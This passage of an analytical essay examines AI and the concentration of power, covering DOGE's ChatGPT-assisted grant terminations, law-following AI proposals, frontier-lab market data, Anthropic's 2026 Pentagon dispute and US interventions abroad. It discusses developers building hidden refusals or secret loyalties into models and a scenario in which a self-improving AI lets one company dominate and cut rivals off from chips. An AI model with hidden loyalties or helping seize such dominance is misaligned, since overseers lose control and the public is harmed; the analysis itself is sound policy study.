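The clearest documented case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars and writers. According to District Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), peer reviewers normally assess a grant proposal, staff make a recommendation, and a council of mostly private citizens reviews it before the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council more than 90% of the time.

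In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million. International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that two DOGE employees with no background in the humanities or grant administration controlled the selection. They used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The prompt, which Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* reproduces, asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. The Miami Herald reports that a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The answers went into a spreadsheet with recommendations from the agency's staff.

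The table compares who could object at each stage. Its last column imagines an agency in which software carries out the whole termination.

| Stage | Normal award | Terminations of April 2025 | Fully automated termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Peer reviewers and staff can object | Agency staff can object, but DOGE decides | Nobody reads the file |
| Outside advice | The council can object | DOGE consults no scholars | Nobody gives advice |
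| Approval | The chair can refuse | The acting chairman can refuse, but DOGE presses him to move faster | The software acts on standing authority |
| Afterwards | The applicant can sue | Recipients sue and question the officials | Recipients can sue, but depend on the agency's logs |

The comparison is imperfect, because the statute does not require the council's advice before every action against an existing grant. DOGE itself bypassed the reviewers, and it could have done so with a keyword search instead of ChatGPT. AI let two people quickly produce written reasons for a mass termination.

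In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) explains that the government could not excuse itself by blaming a tool it had chosen. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that she had suspended the terminations after less than four months, but the final judgment took 13 months, and the government appealed in July 2026.

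The plaintiffs' case relied on evidence left by the people involved. The government at first produced only 23 documents from the agency, and McMahon had to order it to hand over the shared spreadsheet and let DOGE staff testify. A fully automated agency would have no such witnesses. Complete logs might be better evidence than an official's memory, but only if the law forced the agency to keep and disclose them.

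### The case for presidential control

Defenders of presidential control regard much of this friction as undemocratic. Voters can remove a president, but not a career official who quietly blocks the policy they voted for. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in Slaughter that officials must be removable to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turned a duty to execute the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. Roberts has the better argument when officials obstruct lawful orders. An official who delays a lawful rule uses the same methods as one who delays an illegal order, and neither was elected. LawAI accepts that AI could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters.

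Roberts's argument is weaker for an AI workforce. Voters can punish a president only for what they know about, and they have often learned of abuses from the kind of employee AI would replace. They also judge thousands of decisions with one vote, and cannot vote again on a second-term president. It is also hard to call a decision the president's if a model made it by guessing his opinion about a permit he has never heard of.

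Distant officials in China also delay orders or report false figures, and AI would help the country's leaders control them. The leaders don't need a case like Slaughter, because the Party already controls the appointment and removal of officials and judges. Chinese scholars in the position of the American grant holders would have no independent court to turn to. As with soldiers, Americans would probably lose more than Chinese citizens if officials stopped refusing unlawful orders. But courts, elections and state governments remain outside the president's chain of command, so this change alone would erase only part of the difference between the two countries.

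### AI that puts the law first

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, should obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal instructions, as Forethought proposes for military AI. It would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, an idea that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before giving an agent public power, the government should verify that it obeys the law, even when someone instructs it to break the law.

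The humanities grants show how a president could get round this by dividing an illegal task into steps that each look lawful. DOGE asked ChatGPT only to label project descriptions, which is not obviously illegal. People broke the law by how they used the labels and by ending the grants without the authority to do so. An agent that carried out the whole termination might have recognised the problem, but one that saw only a single step could not have.

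Someone must also decide what the law is. A February 2025 executive order binds all executive branch employees to the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general. If the same rule covered AI agents, they would follow the president's reading wherever no court had ruled, and the proposal would differ little from having them simply obey the president. If the agents relied on their own reading, the companies that trained them would gain power over government that nobody voted to give them. A narrower rule that seems workable would have agents obey every court order, refuse flagrant violations and refer doubtful cases to a named official. A court could question that official, although someone who receives thousands of referrals a day may approve them all.

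Whoever can retrain an agent can also remove its respect for the law. Rozenshtein points out that Meta cannot stop the government from using Llama to monitor government staff, because the model is openly available. Meta could not stop the government from retraining it either. Congress could create an independent body to test agents and approve changes, but after Slaughter the president could probably dismiss its members if they exercised executive power. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could do the testing but could not enforce the results, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom it can remove.

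Congress still controls federal spending, and could bar agencies from spending money on an AI agent until the office had reported on it. Rozenshtein expects presidents to veto limits on their own power, and doubts that Congress could override them, since each party favors presidential power when it holds the presidency. A law that took effect in January 2029 would partly avoid this problem, because neither party yet knows who will be president then.

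## Market data on the companies that control frontier AI

A president who wanted an AI workforce would have to get it from one of a few companies, so in a US-led transition, power might end up with the owners of those companies instead of the president. Market data show how far a few firms dominate frontier AI (the most capable systems available at a given time), but they don't show what the owners would do with a larger lead.

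### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25%. The five firms' combined share was up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. Epoch derives these unaudited figures from company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres.

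OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models but rent nearly all their compute, mostly from the large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer used, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The table also shows who controls each company.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% interval | Who controls the votes |
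|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | A non-profit foundation appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes in its parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Seven co-founders have 50.1%, but a trust elects most directors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mark Zuckerberg has a majority |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Elon Musk has a majority in its parent, SpaceX |

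No developer is close to a monopoly. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks all five developers together probably used less than half.

But the companies are less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Google competes with Anthropic, rents it chips and owns more than $100 billion of its shares. Amazon also rents chips to Anthropic and has a stake of similar size. SpaceX rents computing to both Anthropic and Google. If one of the large chip owners shut out a rival, it could hurt that rival more than any competing product could.

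### How reliable the financial figures are

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it went public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives its annual revenue, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives later figures from an amended filing. US law requires auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the figures for part of a year.

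OpenAI is still private. Its quarterly revenue figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The other OpenAI figures in the table come from a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
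| Anthropic, revenue July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing, no audit required |
| OpenAI, revenue July–September 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed people |
| Anthropic, value at its listing price | About $1.1 trillion | Price times existing shares |
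| OpenAI, value in its latest funding round | $1.25 trillion | Press report on a private deal |

Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it is higher than what a growing company has earned. Four quarters at $10 billion would total $40 billion, not $50 billion. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past. Anthropic is probably ahead, but outsiders can't tell exactly how far.

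Valuations are a poor measure of power because they reflect investors' expectations and change quickly. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price of $83 and later traded 45% above it. Commitments to pay for computing are a better guide to the companies' plans, and for firms that rent their chips they are the closest equivalent to capital spending. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing and the infrastructure behind it, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

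### Who can outvote whom

The public can now buy shares in Anthropic, but it cannot outvote the founders on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

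Zuckerberg has no comparable trust above him at Meta, while Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. OpenAI's foundation can in principle dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its board did so in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees may therefore decide who wins a conflict at the top of both companies, but like soldiers, they lose that power if AI does their work.

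### What the industry's money bought in the 2026 elections

AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, favours lighter federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48.

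Those success rates are misleading, since Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future did help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary, although it spent $8 million there and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

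Musk gave far more than either group. Federal filings show that he spent over $445 million, including $205 million on a losing Senate candidate in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. He got poor value for the money. His spending was not mainly about AI, but it is the best available test of whether a technology billionaire can buy an election.

But the AI companies could spend much more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day, more than the $117 million that the two AI groups spent. Donations to candidates who are likely to win anyway may also buy access to lawmakers, which election results do not measure. The 2026 elections are therefore decent evidence that money alone does not control American voters, but weak evidence about lobbying.

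### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Whether one company could pull away from the rest matters more than the companies' present size. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, which they define as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect companies to use their best systems first to automate their own AI research. The leading company would then be best able to extend its lead. It might also release less of what it builds, to keep the advantage for itself.

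Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival when it automates its research, and automation makes progress ten times faster, the company will make progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace before the rival reaches the same point. If automation only doubled the speed, the company would make six months' worth of progress in that time.

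Thirty months is within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought would bring a decisive military advantage. But once the rival has automated too, both move at the same speed and the gap stops growing, with the leader still only three months ahead by the calendar. Its advantage lasts only if its research keeps accelerating, or if it uses those three months to hold the rival back. Research also needs experiments, which take chips and time, so a tenfold increase in researchers' output might not make progress ten times faster, and factories and armies would speed up even less.

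Altman has reportedly described to his staff how a leader might hold rivals back. The account comes from The Information, which relied on people familiar with the meeting. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) summarizes it in most detail. In the week of 13 October 2026, Altman set out three ways the race could end:

- An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, audits the most powerful systems before release and controls the world's use of compute. Altman reportedly favours this.
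- The leading laboratories merge into one organization, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. He called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- One developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and cuts its rivals off from chips. He called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Sam Altman called the last of his three scenarios, in which one company dominates all rivals, terrible and described it as a way to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He also reportedly said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. Executives have reasons to make their technology sound important, so his remarks are weak evidence that such dominance is likely.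 In none of the three scenarios do several companies keep competing in a market.

### Whether a company could keep its best models to itself

A company that hid its best system would also give up the income from selling it. Anthropic's customers pay mainly by use, and the company needs a great deal of money for chips. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before a listing that raised $81.3 billion, so it could meet the coming year's $69.8 billion of commitments without selling anything. It appears able to afford to withhold a model for three months, but withholding models for years would ruin it unless the hidden system earned money in some other way.

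Stix and colleagues warn that power could build up inside a company unnoticed by outsiders and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover internal use. Governments may therefore have more authority over internal use than they exercise, though they would have a harder time finding out that a system exists. Stix and colleagues recommend limits on who inside a company may use its strongest systems, an internal board to oversee that use, and reports to government agencies before it begins.

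### Income that no longer depends on people

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a slower danger that doesn't depend on secrecy. It compares AI to oil. Rulers funded by oil need educated, healthy and contented citizens less than rulers funded by taxes on those citizens' work, and many oil states have treated their people accordingly. If AI does most work, companies will no longer need workers, governments will no longer need the taxes those workers pay, and both will lose a selfish reason to look after ordinary people.

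The AI companies' accounts do not yet show that they can do without ordinary people's incomes. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each paid it at least $100,000 over a year, and most of them presumably sell to people who live on wages, directly or through other firms. The American government gets about four fifths of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, so mass automation would devastate its finances before freeing it from dependence on voters.

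Norway is a well-known exception to the oil comparison. It was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. That is encouraging for the United States, whose institutions are much older than its AI industry. But Norwegians kept their jobs and their ability to strike, and they still staffed the government. Transformative AI could take away some of that bargaining power. So although good institutions can survive oil wealth, as Norway's did, it is unclear whether they can survive the replacement of workers.

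### The evidence of competition

So far, no company has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model stayed there about seven weeks. The three-month lead in the calculation is about as long as any since GPT-4's. A seven-week lead with the same tenfold acceleration would amount to about 16 months of progress.

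Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed close to the best closed models. Since January 2026 they have trailed by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag was larger in hacking and other cyber skills, where exclusive access would help a plotter most. It was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Ramez Naam, a technologist who spent 13 years at Microsoft, sees this kind of competition as a reason for hope. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) regards the concentration of power as the greatest risk from AI and wants many competing models that people can use to check each other. He argues that customers can switch between AI models very easily, whereas network effects tied them to operating systems. He thinks several closed models are much safer than one, and that open models add further protection. He would change his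 mind if a single model could threaten human extinction by itself.

Naam is persuasive about the market for AI services, but customers can switch only to models that are on sale, and Epoch's index covers only models that outsiders can test. If a company stopped releasing its best models, the index would show it falling behind even if it was pulling ahead. The count of 17 changes also tracks models rather than companies, so it may include cases in which a company's new model overtook its older one.

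The best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese open models are thus one of the checks on private power in America, and an American lead large enough to leave Chinese developers behind would weaken that check.

### Why an alliance with the government is harder to stop

A company that wanted to rule the United States would first have to overcome the American government, which has an army, police and courts. The government could arrest the company's executives, and the company could not move or hide its data centres. OpenAI alone used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. The government can also restrict chip exports and, under the Defense Production Act, make companies put its orders first. To win openly, a company would need weapons that work against the state, as in Forethought's scenario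 of a secret build-up. There are only forecasts of how likely a company leader is to attempt this, since market data cannot measure it.

An alliance avoids nearly all these obstacles, because the company supplies AI and engineers while the government supplies force and legal authority. Officials who ought to investigate the company would depend on it, and could reward it with chips, electricity and contracts. Competition would offer less protection, because the government could shut out competitors.

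Even well-meant arrangements can move in this direction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a body to regulate themselves, and Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might tell the government about their internal systems in return for energy and better security. However, only the officials involved in the deal would learn about these secret systems. Congress or the courts would need the same information for the disclosure to work as a check.

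Musk's relationship with the president shows how close such an alliance can get and how easily it can break. Musk controls an AI developer and a company that launches military satellites, and in 2025 he led DOGE for the president. By June of that year, he and the president were insulting each other in public.

### Chinese companies under the Party

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Chinese developers are private companies too, but the Communist Party has organizations inside them, and the state holds small stakes with special rights in parts of some large technology firms. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, the authorities stopped his company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. In the United States, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's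 terms in 2026 and completed the largest share sale in history the same year.

American AI companies are more independent of their government than Chinese ones, so a takeover by a private company is mainly an American danger. This makes a US-led transition's safety advantage over a Chinese-led one smaller. But independence also lets American companies act as a check on the president, which increases that advantage for as long as they are willing and able to refuse him. An alliance between the White House and a dominant AI company would remove that check and make the American arrangement more like the Chinese one.

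## The 2026 conflicts between the White House and AI companies

An AI company can check a president only if it can refuse him and stay in business. Anthropic tested this in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government blacklisted the company, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal.

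### The contract and the two refusals

The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon saw no security risk in this at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

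The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had installed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, though a better model might be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, which would mean that some abuses could be lawful.

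According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. So in public, the two sides were arguing about who decides on such uses, not about any planned operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

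### Punishment and a substitute

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to remove Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

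Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. It said the deal had limits similar to Anthropic's, but the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, as Musk's xAI had already agreed to do. OpenAI's contract ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but the two contracts do differ. An administration could change OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, but not Anthropic's, by rewriting Pentagon policy.

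The government's later conduct is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

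### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed separate suits in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains.

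On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

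The case in Washington, however, went against Anthropic. In April the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI during an active conflict than to one company's finances. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant under this statute. In their view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. They also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that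 the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

The majority's fear has some basis. Anthropic cannot change an installed model, but it trains each new version and could build hidden refusals into it. This is the secret loyalty problem from the Pentagon's point of view. But every developer has that power, including those that accept all lawful uses of their models. The risk is a good reason to test every model before use, as the Pentagon already does, but a poor reason to exclude the company that openly announced its limits. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's definition of "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", which almost any software company does to its own product.

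On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude.

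### From one company to the whole industry

By September the conflict had widened from one contract to regulation of the whole industry. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development. On 14 September Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to a CNN report quoted by The UnPopulist (2026), which tracks abuses of presidential power. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, objects in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026) that Trump presents himself as indispensable and ordinary institutions as inadequate. Trump's reply also doesn't answer the symmetry objection, because a president cannot be the guardrail against his own misuse of AI.

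On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in Washington, Amodei and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the companies' models, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The companies signed voluntarily, and the accord appears to have no legal force.

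Trump signed Executive Order 14434 the same day. It requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). Officials must also propose a federal definition of the term (Eastern Eye, *Trump’s AI power move*). The definition may matter more than the name if later rules or contracts rely on it.

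On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites the Wall Street Journal's description of the force's charter, which also covers how companies report breaches and hacks and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

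The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump can dismiss all four of its leaders, including Ferguson since the Slaughter ruling, so they are poorly placed to restrain him. Clayton has also adopted the argument for racing, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

| Measure in 2026 | Legal force in late November |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies to stop using Claude (27 February) | None; Lin ruled it unlawful |
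| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic (27 February) | None; Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the "adversary" statute (3 March) | None; Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act (3 March) | Binding on the Pentagon and its contractors |
| Trump's statement about guardrails (14 September) | None |
| White House Accord (29 September) | Voluntary |
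| Executive Order 14434 (29 September) | Binding on executive agencies, but mainly about terminology |
| Super Intelligence Force (4 October) | Can make recommendations; no announced power over companies |

Only one of these measures still restricts an AI company, and it applies to Anthropic because Anthropic insisted on limits. Some states have binding AI laws of their own.

### The case for letting elected officials decide

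Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that if the military depends on a supplier's AI, and the supplier reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure that the AI will work when they need it. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

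People worried about the power of AI companies have reason to take this argument seriously. In 2022 Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. Nobody elected him or Amodei to make such decisions. Amodei himself wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The argument justifies changing suppliers, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with, but not forbidding contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work. The word "lawful" also restricts the government less than it seems to, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and Hegseth had dismissed the most senior military ones. Internal supervision was also weak. Bot Mutiny reports that Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025,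 and that only three of ten authorized posts in the field were filled in February 2026. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Congress has a better claim than either the president or a company to settle the question, since it is elected and could write both limits into a law that bound every supplier.

### What the refusal achieved

The dispute can be taken as evidence that American pluralism works. Anthropic, a private company, defied the president, and a judge suspended most of his measures 17 days after it sued. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. The judge who dissented in Washington was a Republican appointee. Anthropic still completed its record share sale.

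The dispute can also be taken as evidence that refusal changes little. The Pentagon had another supplier the same day, and a ruling now lets it exclude a company for its openly stated limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon would not have to accept the two limits, because it could still buy AI from a company that did not ask for them.

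The second reading seems more accurate about how well the public is protected, although the first is right about how well the company is protected. A few soldiers who refuse may stop an illegal order, but a government buying AI needs only one willing company. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Competition therefore makes it easier for a president to bypass a company that refuses.

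The government's interest in Mythos suggests that a company with a clearly better model has more bargaining power. But the more the government needs a model, the more reason it has to compel the company to supply it, as Hegseth threatened to do.

The case shows that an American AI company can refuse a president and prosper, and that an administration may use a national security law against a domestic company after a public quarrel. But one case is weak evidence of how often companies would refuse. Anthropic's founders control most of its votes, and the entire two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that depended on military contracts would have had far more to lose. The case also cannot show that the punishment made other companies comply, since xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic was punished. The administration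 did not need Claude to stay in power, and a president who needed an AI system for that might not wait for the courts.

### What a Chinese company would face

No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the army, so a comparison must rely mainly on the law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The country's law on suing the government excludes acts of state in national defence, so a company in Anthropic's position probably could not sue. It would also risk losing much more than a customer, judging by what happened to Jack Ma's Ant Group. Some Chinese companies may resist quietly, by delaying or supplying a worse product, but outsiders would not hear of it.

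The United States is therefore far safer than China for a company that refuses its government. This safety helps American citizens less than it helps the company, because their government, like China's, can get the same AI from someone else. Citizens would benefit more if public refusals led Congress to set limits, which could not happen in China if the refusal were hidden.

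## The record of American power abroad since 1945

About 96% of the people who would live through a US-led transition are outside the United States. Anthropic could take the American government to court, but foreign countries usually cannot, and their citizens cannot vote in American elections. The best evidence of how the United States might treat them is how it has used its power since 1945, when it became the world's strongest state.

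### Three datasets of interventions

Political scientists have built three large datasets on American intervention abroad. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) lists American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) records American and Soviet (later Russian) attempts to swing foreign elections. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft 2023) covers American military interventions of all kinds since 1776.

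| Dataset | Period | What it counts | American cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Rourke | 1947–89 | Attempts to replace a foreign government | 64 covert, 6 overt |
| Levin | 1946–2000 | Costly acts meant to help or hurt one side in a foreign election | 81 |
| Kushi and Toft | 1776–2019 | Threats, displays and uses of military force | Almost 400 |

O'Rourke calls an attempt covert if the United States did not publicly acknowledge its role, and requires at least three primary documents for each case. The American-backed side took power in 25 of the 64 covert cases (39%). The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64, and at least six operations aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. The United States promoted democracy in an authoritarian state in one case in eight.

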